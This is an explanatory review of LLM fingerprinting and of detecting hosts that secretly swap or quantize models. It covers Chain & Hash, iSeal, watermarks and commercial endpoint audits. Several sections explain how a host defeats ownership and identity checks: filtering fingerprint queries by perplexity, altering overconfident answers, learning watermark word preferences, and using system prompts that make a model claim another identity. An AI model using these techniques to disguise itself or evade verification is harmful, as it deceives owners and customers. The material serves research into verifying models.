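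For LLMs, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, let a calculation choose the answers. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ, the required response is number

j = Hash(qᵢ, Q, R) mod 256

where Q is the full set of questions, R is the list of responses, and "mod 256" means the remainder after dividing by 256. The hash function always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can predict the output without computing it. The owner then fine-tunes the model to give the required responses.

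Deriving the required responses from a hash of the questions makes it much harder to adapt the questions to an unrelated model. If an accuser rewords a question so that the suspect model gives the required response, the new wording changes the hash, and with it the required responses to all ten questions. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the judge doesn't have to trust the accuser's account of how the responses were chosen. If two parties both show valid fingerprints, the one who can show theirs on the earliest public version of the model wins the dispute.

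The judge accepts a claim if the suspect gives at least two of the ten required responses. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model gives each one with probability p = 0.001, based on their measurements. The false positive rate is then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ ≈ 0.0000448

or about 1 in 22,000. This figure applies to one set of questions fixed in advance. An accuser who could try 22,000 sets on an unrelated model and submit only the best would expect about one of them to pass. Russinovich and colleagues do give a far smaller bound of (1/256)¹⁰, but that is the chance of guessing all ten responses, and a claim needs only two. A timestamp would at least prevent the accuser from trying the sets on the suspect itself.

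Like any planted fingerprint, the method can't protect a model that has already leaked. Planting the fingerprint took between 8 minutes and 10 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Most benchmark scores changed little, but in one case the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 6.2%. *iSeal* points out that an owner using a planted fingerprint must reveal at least one question and answer to prove a claim. With Chain & Hash, the judge needs all ten questions to recompute the hashes, so after one public dispute other hosts could block the entire set.

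Requiring five correct responses instead of two would reduce the rate of accidental matches to about 1 in 4 trillion, and an unaltered copy would still match almost every time. But when Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the model's answers, only two of the ten responses were still correct, so a host who did the same would avoid a match under the stricter rule.

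## Experiments in which a host hides a fingerprint

A host can hide a copied model in ways other than rewording its answers. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host who can refuse queries and alter answers to avoid a match. They report that all of the owner's test queries failed for eight of the ten schemes.

### The host and the ten schemes

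The host in these experiments has the copied model's weights and can study them before offering the model to customers. The host knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the owner's secret queries. The experiments also assume that the host has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise it could serve that model and would have no reason to copy one.

Six of the schemes rely on unusual answers that the developer plants in the model. They include Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Scalable Fingerprinting, an earlier scheme by some of the same researchers. *ImF* (2025) pairs natural-looking requests with sentence-long answers. FPEdit changes a small part of the weights so that the model responds to a short phrase such as "ML CONFERENCE" with "NeurIPS", a machine-learning conference. EditMF plants invented facts, such as the name of the protagonist in a novel that doesn't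 exist.

Three more schemes use prompts tuned by a computer search to produce a chosen answer. ProFLingo and RoFL leave the model unchanged, while MergePrint also trains it to give that answer. The tenth scheme, an early version of Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark, marked answers about health instead of answers in French.

Nasery and colleagues used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of fingerprint queries that failed to produce a match and how useful the model remained. They calculated usefulness as the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks, as a percentage of its original accuracy. The benchmarks cover following instructions, school mathematics, difficult science questions and short factual questions.

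### Four weaknesses

Many owners check for the exact wording of a planted answer, so a small change defeats the check. In one *ImF* example, the owner asks the model for a ten-word summary of what scientific journals discussed in 2014 and 2015. The owner expects a particular sentence beginning "Journals discussed". After the host's changes, the model gave a summary that covered the same topics but began "Global environmental issues". This summary would satisfy a customer just as well, but it would fail the owner's check.

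A second weakness is that a model gives a memorised answer an unusually high probability. One Chain & Hash query is about the thorny branches of the bougainvillea, and its planted answer is "Every". An ordinary model would give each possible first word only a modest probability, because the reply could begin in many ways, whereas a model with the planted answer gives "Every" a very high one. The host has the weights and can read these probabilities, so it can alter answers with suspiciously high ones and leave most others alone. *KinGuard* (2026), which proposes a different scheme, likewise warns that forcing a fixed response leaves anomalies in the output.

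Training the model less strongly to give the answer would make the answer harder to spot. But Nasery and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on unrelated data would then be more likely to erase it.

Some fingerprint queries also look nothing like what customers write. A typical RoFL query is a string of Russian, Chinese and English fragments. A host can detect such text by its log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token, which Rawat and colleagues also used to detect distillation. This measure almost completely separated 128 RoFL queries from real users' messages to chatbots. A host could therefore refuse the fingerprint queries and rarely refuse a customer. The owner might notice the refusals, but they would prove little, because honest hosts use similar filters to block attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

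Fingerprint queries that read like ordinary prompts can avoid detection. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to pick out fingerprint queries, it flagged those from Instructional Fingerprinting but none from Scalable Fingerprinting or their own scheme.

The fourth weakness affects schemes whose fingerprint answers share a feature. Training can spread that feature to ordinary answers, where the host can study it without knowing the secret queries. In the watermark scheme, the shared feature is a preference for certain words after certain other words. The developer trains this preference for only one subject, but Nasery and colleagues also found it when they prompted the model with common English words. About 35% of the resulting texts showed the watermark at a significance level that only 1% of unwatermarked texts should reach. The host can use such texts to learn part of the secret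 preference and then weaken it.

### Evasion and its cost

The study's abstract claims complete evasion for all ten schemes, but the detailed results are less uniform. The third column below gives the headline result. The fourth gives the result under a looser check, in which the owner accepted either a close match or the planted answer, or its key part, anywhere in the reply. The loss of usefulness refers to the looser check where there is one.

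| Scheme | Weaknesses | Queries that failed | Failed under a looser check | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | All four | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Exact wording, overconfidence, leakage | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| *ImF* | Exact wording, overconfidence | 100% | 100% | Under 10% |
| Chain & Hash | Exact wording, overconfidence | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
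| FPEdit | Exact wording | 100% | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | Exact wording | 94% | About 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Very little |
| MergePrint | Exact wording, overconfidence, unnatural queries | 100% | Not applicable | Very little |
| RoFL | Unnatural queries | 100% | Not applicable | Very little |
| ProFLingo | Unnatural queries | 100% | Not applicable | Very little |
| Watermark | Leakage | 65% | Not applicable | 8% |

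The losses are relative, so a 5% loss would reduce a benchmark score of 60% to 57%. Filtering queries barely reduces accuracy. Altering answers reduces it more, especially on short factual questions, where the first few words may be the whole answer. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

FPEdit was harder to evade because the model gives the planted answer a lower probability than under other schemes, so the host has more trouble telling which answers to alter. EditMF resisted evasion best among the schemes with planted answers, at least on Llama. The model's owner can ask about the invented novel in several ways and needs only one correct reply. In the table's looser check, the owner used four wordings.

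These results cover chat models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Nasery and colleagues didn't test models that use software tools or reason at length before answering, and the four benchmarks may miss quality changes that customers would notice. A host can also weaken planted fingerprints by combining the outputs of several models, according to *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026).

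### Strict and loose matching

An owner can respond to altered wording by relaxing the check. Suppose the planted answer to "What is the capital of France?" were "Paris". The strictest check requires the reply to begin with "Paris", so "The capital of France is Paris" would fail. A looser check accepts "Paris" anywhere in the reply. For a longer planted answer, the owner can relax the check further by looking only for a keyword.

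With Instructional Fingerprinting, a keyword check reduced the success rate of the simplest alteration to 38% of queries, but a more elaborate alteration still hid the fingerprint in 87.5%. When the host altered only the answers to which the model assigned a suspiciously high probability, every fingerprint query failed even under the keyword check, and the model lost less than 5% of its usefulness.

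Looser checks also make false matches more likely. The *ImF* query about scientific journals includes an instruction to mention fossil fuels, bleaching and the journal's request for anonymity. Any competent model would use those words, so a keyword check for them would match almost every model.

Nasery and colleagues measure how many queries fail to match, but an owner can still recognise a copy when most queries fail. In the Chain & Hash experiment with 128 planted answers, 5% of the queries still matched, or about six. If the owner asked all 128 questions and required at least four matches, they would recognise the altered copy about 89% of the time, assuming each query has an independent 5% chance of matching.

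The false positive rate of this rule depends on how often an unrelated model gives a planted answer. At the 0.1% that Russinovich and colleagues assume, the rule would wrongly match about 1 unrelated model in 100,000. But 0.1% may be too low for a looser check, since a model could easily use a word like "Every" somewhere in its reply. At 1%, the rule would wrongly match about 4% of unrelated models. An owner who relaxes the check therefore has to measure the false positive rate again.

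### Ordinary changes and deliberate evasion

Designers of fingerprints usually test ordinary robustness, which is whether a fingerprint survives changes that people make for reasons unrelated to it, such as fine-tuning and quantization. Adversarial robustness is whether the fingerprint survives changes that a host makes to hide it.

RoFL tunes its queries on several modified copies of the model so that they still work after fine-tuning, and MergePrint does something similar for merging. Both precautions deal with changes to the weights, but a host can refuse the queries without changing the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* distinguishes methods that remove a fingerprint by further training from those that suppress it while the model is running.

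Making a fingerprint robust to fine-tuning can make it easier for a host to hide. Firm memorisation helps a planted answer survive fine-tuning, but it also makes the model produce that answer with high certainty, which the host can use to identify it.

Many fingerprinting schemes don't reliably survive ordinary changes to a model. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned three models in six ways each and checked every result five times. Instructional Fingerprinting and Scalable Fingerprinting each worked in all five checks for only 1 of the 18 combinations. Both failed completely when half of a model's weights were set to zero, a way of shrinking models called pruning.

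Testing against one deliberate attack isn't enough to establish adversarial robustness. *ImF* describes its own attack, in which the host instructs the model to watch for fingerprint queries and answer them normally. Nasery and colleagues still evaded *ImF* completely by altering the model's answers as it produced them. *EverTracer* (2025), which looks for signs that a model has memorised particular texts, reports good results after pruning and merging but acknowledges that it leaves open whether the scheme would survive a method built to erase fingerprints.

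Newer papers assume hosts with different capabilities. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports robustness to fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and changes to the input. The host in *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) can modify the weights and filter queries. The paper doesn't list altering answers as a threat, even though the owner checks how each answer begins. *SIF* (2026), a scheme for models that handle both images and text, allows for a host who monitors queries and substitutes answers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) assumes that the host may rewrite answers and may know the general design, but doesn't know the owner's private templates or test queries.

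### LLMPrint and what the host knows

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint, which recognises a model by its slight preferences between pairs of words, against hosts with different amounts of knowledge. To disrupt the fingerprint, they fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B that the method had already recognised.

| What the host knows | Copies still recognised |
|---|---|
| The owner's prompts and word pairs | 0% |
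| The method, its settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general idea | 96.7% |

Hu and colleagues describe this as strong robustness, but about 83% of the copies escaped detection when the host had partial knowledge. This host is the closest to the one Nasery and colleagues assume, who knows the method but not the owner's secrets. Hu and colleagues consider such detailed knowledge unrealistic, and an owner could keep the opening instruction and settings private. However, their paper publishes the default instruction, so an owner who used it would give the host part of that knowledge.

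The three attacks were adapted to LLMPrint, so they are more informative than tests of ordinary fine-tuning. However, they covered only one reference model. They also changed only the weights, so they don't show what would happen if a host altered the answers. Hu and colleagues report detection rates for the altered copies but not how useful the copies remained. LLMPrint's designers ran the attacks themselves, and no outside team appears to have tested the method against a host trying to evade it.

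LLMPrint did well against hosts who filter queries. A filter designed to detect manipulative prompts let 95% of the fingerprint prompts through, and a log-perplexity filter let 80.7% through. With the remaining prompts, LLMPrint still recognised at least 92.2% of fine-tuned copies, compared with 94.4% without a filter. Hu and colleagues set the log-perplexity filter to block only about 1 in 1,000 ordinary exam questions, so a stricter filter might stop more fingerprint prompts but also block more of customers' ordinary questions.

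### iSeal and a host who controls the answers

The first row of the table also matters after a dispute in which the owner had to reveal the prompts. *iSeal*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), addresses this problem and assumes that the host can also alter the answers.

A trusted registry first gives the owner a secret key, which determines an encoder, a program that turns an ordinary sentence x into a coded string E(x). The owner then fine-tunes the model to recover the sentence from the string. In a dispute, a judge sends E(x) to the suspect model M′ and accepts the claim if

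J(D(M′(E(x))), x) > α

J measures how much two texts overlap in words and short phrases, and α is the required similarity. D decodes an error-correcting code, which adds redundant information to the model's answer so that the judge can recover the sentence even if the host has changed part of the answer. The judge uses a different sentence in each dispute, so a host who has learned an earlier pair shouldn't be able to prepare for the next.

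In its designers' tests, *iSeal* recognised every fingerprinted model under attacks that included deleting words, substituting synonyms, paraphrasing the answer and training the model to forget one disclosed pair. Older schemes failed under several of these attacks. But the only attacks the paper describes as adaptive were attempts to trigger the fingerprint with a wrong key, not to hide it.

The published proof also treats the encoder as linear and covers only a host who has seen a limited number of matching inputs and outputs. With enough of these pairs, someone can in principle reconstruct a linear function. A host sees each coded query and the sentence the model recovers from it, so repeated checks could gradually weaken the protection.

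*iSeal* avoids the weakness of exact wording, but its coded strings don't look like natural language, so a host may be able to filter them out, as Nasery and colleagues did with RoFL queries. The conference paper reports no test against such a filter, and no outside team appears to have run one.

### Watermarks across many answers

The owner checks for Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark by asking 1,000 questions in French and looking for the favoured words in the combined replies. In their experiments on three models, every check detected the watermark under 25 common deployment conditions, including quantization, fine-tuning and paraphrasing.

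They also tried five attacks on their own scheme. They fine-tuned the model on French conversations in two ways, told it to answer in English, started its answers in English, and used a paraphraser trained to remove watermarks of this kind. These attacks weakened the mark in individual answers, but it remained detectable across 1,000 answers. None of the five involved trying to learn which words the owner had chosen to favour.

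Nasery and colleagues did try this, so the watermark is the only one of these three schemes that outsiders have tested with an attack designed for it. They counted a query as a match if its answer alone showed the mark at the 1% significance level, and 65% of queries failed this test. The attack raised the median p-value (the probability of so strong a mark appearing by chance) from about 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.05.

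An owner who combines the answers could still have strong evidence. If the answers are independent and similar in length, their Z-scores combine roughly as

Z = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ) / √n

A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Z-score of about 1.64. If the average score after the attack were close to that, 100 answers would give a combined score of about 16, far higher than an unmarked model would produce by chance. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would help the owner, and consider this scheme more secure than those based on memorised answers. Neither team appears to have tested the combined check against an attack that learns the favoured words.

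More queries also give the host more chances to notice which subject the owner keeps asking about. A host who discovered that the mark appeared only in French could refuse all questions in French, but would lose customers who need French.

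## Controlled tests of whether a swapped model is noticed

A customer who gets odd answers from a provider usually can't find out which model wrote them. Researchers can avoid this problem by running both the advertised model and the substitute themselves, so they know where each answer came from and can count a test's mistakes. Cai and colleagues evaluated several tests this way. They considered a provider who serves a quantized copy or a smaller model, mixes genuine and substituted answers at random, or recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. They ran experiments on quantized copies and random mixing, but argued that recognising benchmark questions is a danger without measuring it.

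### Quantized copies and smaller models

Quantized copies were very hard to notice. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. They tried two 8-bit formats and four kinds of classifier, and all 32 accuracies fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

Cai and colleagues cite results from Sun and colleagues in which classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same series. A host who swaps in a smaller model therefore runs a much greater risk of detection than one who quantizes the right model.

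Benchmark scores show the same pattern. The table gives some of the average scores, in percent, on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult science questions (GPQA):

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 | 88.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 77.8 | 87.5 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 65.4 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, 8-bit | 62.3 | 61.6 | 20.2 |

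Passing off the 8B model as the 70B model would lower the MMLU score by about 15 points. Quantizing the 70B model lowers it by only 0.3 points, and the quantized copy scored higher than the original on GPQA. A low score is also open to dispute if the host doesn't disclose the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because a high temperature can lower scores.

### What a system prompt does to a model's stated identity

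Asking a model for its name can't expose a quantized copy, because the copy has learned the same name. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their 8-bit copies identity questions, 500 times each. The replies named a family and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but not the model's size or precision. When the researchers asked directly about size and precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

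Cai and colleagues then gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI." This made all three much less likely to identify themselves correctly. The prompt sometimes failed, as when a Mistral model replied that Mistral AI had trained it, "not Meta AI". The researchers conclude that quantizing the advertised model is a more reliable deception than giving a different model its name. An honest company can also use such a prompt to give its assistant a brand name, so a wrong name is poor evidence of a swap.

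### Random mixing

Suppose a host sends a share ε of requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the advertised one. If P is the advertised model's distribution of answers and R is the cheaper model's, the customer receives answers from

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

and therefore Q − P = ε(R − P). Every difference in how often the two models give an answer shrinks by the factor ε. The equality test calculates the square of a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy. The distance shrinks by the factor ε and its square by ε². If the host replaces 20% of answers, the distance falls to 20% of its original value and the squared distance to 4%.

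The number of queries a tester needs depends on how the two models' answers differ. In the first example below, the cheaper model gives a particular answer half of the time and the advertised model never gives it. In the second, the cheaper model gives a particular answer 50% of the time and the advertised model gives it 30% of the time. The table shows how many queries give a 95% chance of noticing the swap, with a 5% false alarm rate in the second example.

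| Share of requests replaced | Queries needed with a telltale answer | Queries needed with a difference in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | about 60 |
| 50% | 11 | about 240 |
| 20% | 29 | about 1,500 |
| 10% | 59 | about 5,800 |
| 5% | 119 | about 23,000 |
| 1% | 598 | about 570,000 |

Halving the share of requests that are replaced roughly doubles the number of queries needed in the first example and quadruples it in the second. The first example is also optimistic, because few answers are impossible for the advertised model. If that model gave the telltale answer even 1% of the time, replacing 1% of requests would raise the rate only to about 1.5%, and the tester would again need thousands of queries.

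In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the equality test had some success on larger models when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. But when only 20% of answers did, its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate, so it did no better than chance.

A substitute that differs more from the advertised model is easier to notice. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) simulates mixtures in which answers from Haiku or GLM, two weaker models, replace some of the answers from Opus or Astra. A test of answer accuracy flagged every mixture with at least 25% of the answers replaced. At 10%, it flagged about 94% of the Opus mixtures, but only 47% of the Astra mixtures with Haiku and 54% of those with GLM. One likely reason for the lower Astra rates is that the question bank covers little recent knowledge.

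A tester who knows the substitute can also estimate how often the host uses it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers and strings and count the answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Their estimate is

ε ≈ (f − α) / (q − α)

where f is the share of unusual answers from the endpoint, α the share from the advertised model and q the share from the substitute. For example, if α is 1%, q is 50% and the tester observes 15.7%, the estimate is 30%. If the substitute is unknown, the tester can only assume the extreme case, q = 100%, which gives a lower bound of about 15%.

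IRIS detected a 30% replacement 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that earlier samples had shown to be distinguishable enough. When the substitute was a model sampled in advance, the estimated share was within 4 percentage points of the truth. These results assume that the host keeps ε constant during the test, but a host who suspects an audit could reduce it.

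### The right model can look like the wrong one

A test can also wrongly flag a host that serves the advertised model. Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so two runs of the same model give different texts. A statistical test can allow for this by comparing many answers, but comparing more answers doesn't remove other differences between hosts.

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Different machines and programs carry out a model's calculations in different orders, and the order can also change when a server batches several customers' requests. If two next words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

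These differences are large enough to show in the text. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) use a model's answers to identify the software and type of hardware running it, and report that this works even when the model samples at random. When Cai and colleagues switched off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to commercial services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Treating any mismatch as evidence of a swap would therefore have led a customer to accuse every service they tested.

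Hidden system prompts can have a larger effect. When White and colleagues compared conversations with the same model under different system prompts, the AUC rose from 0.77 for a single pair to 0.94 with 50 conversations for each version. Collecting more conversations makes this problem worse, because the test becomes better at detecting a harmless change of instructions. The size of the effect depends on the model and how much the prompts differ in meaning. Safety filters and model updates can also disturb a behavioural fingerprint, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

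Flagging a quantized copy is an error for an owner tracing lineage, but not for a customer who paid for full precision.

### Distributions of one-word answers

Two methods from 2026 use very simple tasks to tell models apart. In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner asked 165 models for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a coin flip. The test used ten such tasks in four languages, and Bruckner collected 30 answers to each of the 40 prompts from most models. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47.

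The fingerprint is the distribution of answers to each prompt. Bruckner compares two distributions P and Q by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the result is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average of this result over all prompts.

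To measure the error rate, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves and compared every half with halves from the same model and from others. At the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally common, the rate was 7.3%. With eight prompts, or about 120 queries, it was 10.6%. If one endpoint in ten had been swapped, an error rate of 7.3% would mean only about 59% of the flagged endpoints were swapped.

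The real false alarm rate is probably higher, because a customer has to compare answers from two different services. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between answers from two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between answers from different models. When the reference came from another provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

Ten of the 34 provider pairs exceeded a cutoff that 95% of different-model pairs also exceed. Bruckner says these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do, but exceeding the cutoff shows only that they differ more than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. This part of the study also wasn't fully controlled, because Bruckner relied on the names under which providers sold the models, so some of the pairs may include a real substitution.

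The method excludes models that always reason before answering, and nobody has measured how far the fingerprints drift over months. Bruckner argues that a host can't easily filter out the test because its questions are ordinary and the tester can reword them endlessly. However, he leaves testing whether rewording changes the fingerprint to future work.

### Random sequences and configurations

FLIPS, Richardeau and colleagues' method for recognising configurations, prompts a model for a sequence of 500 symbols chosen at random from two, such as "car" and "sun". It then calculates 57 statistics for each sequence. Many come from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and others measure properties such as how often the symbol changes. A classifier uses these statistics to find the closest known configuration.

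The first version of the paper wrongly reported an accuracy of 96.2% from eight queries. Some of the randomness tests returned no value for certain sequences, and the program filled each gap with an average calculated separately for each configuration. The same averages appeared in the training and test data, so they revealed the right answer. Outside researchers reported the error, and without it the original method was only 24.6% accurate.

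Richardeau and colleagues then redesigned the method, which now reaches 60% accuracy with eight queries and the 77% reported earlier with 32. An adapted version of LLMmap reached at most 33%. These results are closed-set, meaning that every configuration tested was on the list of known configurations. When 10% of the configurations were missing from the list, overall accuracy fell to 66%.

Lower temperatures made a configuration easier to recognise. Without a system prompt, FLIPS identified 97.7% of samples at a temperature of 0.4 and 71.5% at 1.0. It recognised a system prompt that encouraged harmful answers 86% of the time, but recognised prompts that described the user as conservative or liberal only 57% and 55% of the time, respectively. The 8-bit copies were harder to recognise than the 4-bit ones.

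Most of its mistakes were about the configuration. Compared with random guessing, it named the wrong base model only about 1% as often and the wrong system prompt 25% as often. A customer could therefore learn more from separate results for the model and its settings than from a single verdict of "different".

### Telling a new configuration from a new model

A test that can separate configurations of one model will also wrongly flag the right model as swapped when it runs in a configuration the test hasn't seen. LLMmap makes the opposite trade-off by tolerating changes in configuration, and in Richardeau and colleagues' comparison it usually failed to distinguish a model from a copy with its safety training disabled. *AdaptPrint* (2026), which bases later questions on the model's earlier answers, also aims to recognise a model under different system prompts and sampling settings.

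Instead of comparing an endpoint with one reference configuration, a tester can compare it with a whole range of honest ones. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how surprising that model finds each answer:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. For each token, s is the negative log-probability, H is the expected value of s under the model, and σ² is its variance. A different temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres them on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The test flags the endpoint if that count is higher than honest configurations normally produce.

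Older tests became much less sensitive when they were adapted to allow for honest variation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports that its test detected complete swaps among five open models better than the equality test did. TokenRhythm's researchers adapted both tests to accept the same 16 to 19 honest configurations as *API-TAIL*. In a setting with short answers, using 200 requests and with 10% of the answers replaced, the adapted tests never detected the main substitutes. *API-TAIL* detected them 33% of the time for one advertised model and 89% for the other.

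The result of a test can depend heavily on which configurations it counts as honest. The developer of one of the advertised models uses a setting on its own service that discourages repeated words. *API-TAIL* passes that service only because its list of honest configurations includes such settings. With a shorter list, the result would have been that the developer was not serving its own model.

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% replacement at least 69% of the time. It failed completely in one of the other three, where the developer's platform served the previous release of a Qwen model with ordinary user settings. When another provider served the same older model, the test detected it 69% of the time. How a host runs the substitute may therefore matter as much as which model it is.

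*API-TAIL* wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of simulated audits for each of 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest. They judged honesty from documentation and a short check of whether each endpoint followed its settings, so a hidden swap could have gone unnoticed. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, which customers of closed models don't have.

### Checks that need help from the provider

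Token probabilities, the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, contain more information than the answer alone. A customer with a copy of the model can compare its probabilities with those the provider reports. In the first version of their paper, Cai and colleagues called this the strongest software method, although they had seen small differences between machines and programs running the same model. In the later version, for the NeurIPS conference, they conclude that the variation between runs on real services defeats the method.

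The customer also has to trust the provider to report the real probabilities, since it could send correct ones only when it suspects a test. A provider can also stop reporting them. Four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025 reported no probabilities.

They therefore favour hardware attestation. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the provider's own staff can't secretly alter. The hardware signs a report containing hashes of the software, and the software checks the hash of the model's weights. The software also holds the key to the customer's connection, so the host can't quietly divert some requests to another model.

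In a test with Llama 3 8B and 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced output speed by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell by 15.4%.

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware manufacturer. The software that runs the model must also be open for inspection, or the customer won't know what the hash represents. Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open model, but for a closed model, a constant hash shows only that the provider always uses the same weights under that name. The customer still has to trust the developer about which weights those are.

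A provider who won't expose its servers to this kind of check could instead work with an outside auditor. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. Before the service starts, the auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count the listed words in a summary to check whether it fits the advertised model.

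The test scores each summary separately, so random mixing doesn't dilute the evidence. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 97.5% to 100% of substituted summaries on average, depending on the subject. The main experiments used only four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the average to 79% on mathematics. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the advertised model 63% of the time.

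Everyone has to trust the auditor to keep the word lists secret and to set up the test with the right models. The provider has to cooperate during the setup and use the add-on, and must not be able to extract the secret lists. The customer also has to trust the provider to produce the answer and the summary with the same model. A provider that used the advertised model only for the summary could pass the check while sending the customer a cheaper model's answer.

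## Audits of commercial endpoints

Researchers who audit a live service can count how many endpoints fail a test, but not how many of those failures are mistakes, because only the host knows which model produced the answers. In one audit, about a third of the endpoints serving Meta's Llama models gave different answers from the published weights. In another, nearly half of the endpoints at three unofficial resellers failed a fingerprint check, but neither figure is an estimate of how often hosts swap models.

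### Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run each model themselves and use its answers as the reference. Their equality test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. One set asked the model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
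2. Collect answers from the reference model and the endpoint at the same temperature, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each.
3. Calculate the distance between the two collections, using the maximum mean discrepancy.
4. Draw two collections from the reference model alone and measure the distance between them. Repeat this 1,000 times to see how large the distance gets by chance.
5. Find the share of these chance distances that are at least as large as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

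If 3 of the 1,000 chance distances were at least as large as the observed one, the p-value would be 0.003, and the endpoint would fail at the audit's 1% significance level. A provider can reasonably run a model at full or half precision, so an endpoint had to differ from both versions to fail. The researchers repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half the time. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

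In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. The audit was harder. Providers return text, not tokens, so the researchers had to compare long strings of characters, and the stricter rules also reduced the test's power. The table shows how often copies that they had altered themselves failed under the audit's conditions, in percent:

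| Altered copy | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8-bit | 0 | 12 | 100 | 92 |
| Watermarked | 12 | 45 | 50 | 6 |

A pass is therefore almost no evidence that a provider was running one of the 8B models without 8-bit quantization. It is better evidence against a complete swap, because in simulations the test always detected when a model from outside the Llama family replaced a Llama model.

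Eleven of the 31 endpoints (35%) failed: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two of Groq's four and one of Fireworks AI's four. Together.ai passed on all four models, although it disclosed that it used quantization. One of the study's three authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together. The paper declares this and says that the team shared no results with any of the audited providers before publication.

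Two of the verdicts were borderline. In the overall results, Amazon's Llama 3 70B endpoint failed 58% of the repeated tests and Replicate's failed 48%, so only Amazon's counted as a failure. The two verdicts are reversed in the paper's separate table for Wikipedia prompts, even though the researchers tested the 70B models only on those prompts. The total number of failing endpoints is 11 either way.

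### What a failed equality test can mean

A host can fail the test while serving the right model if it quantizes, watermarks or fine-tunes that model, or ignores a requested setting. When Gao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 on three models, the test detected the change every time. A failed test therefore can't show whether an endpoint ran another model or only used a lower temperature than requested.

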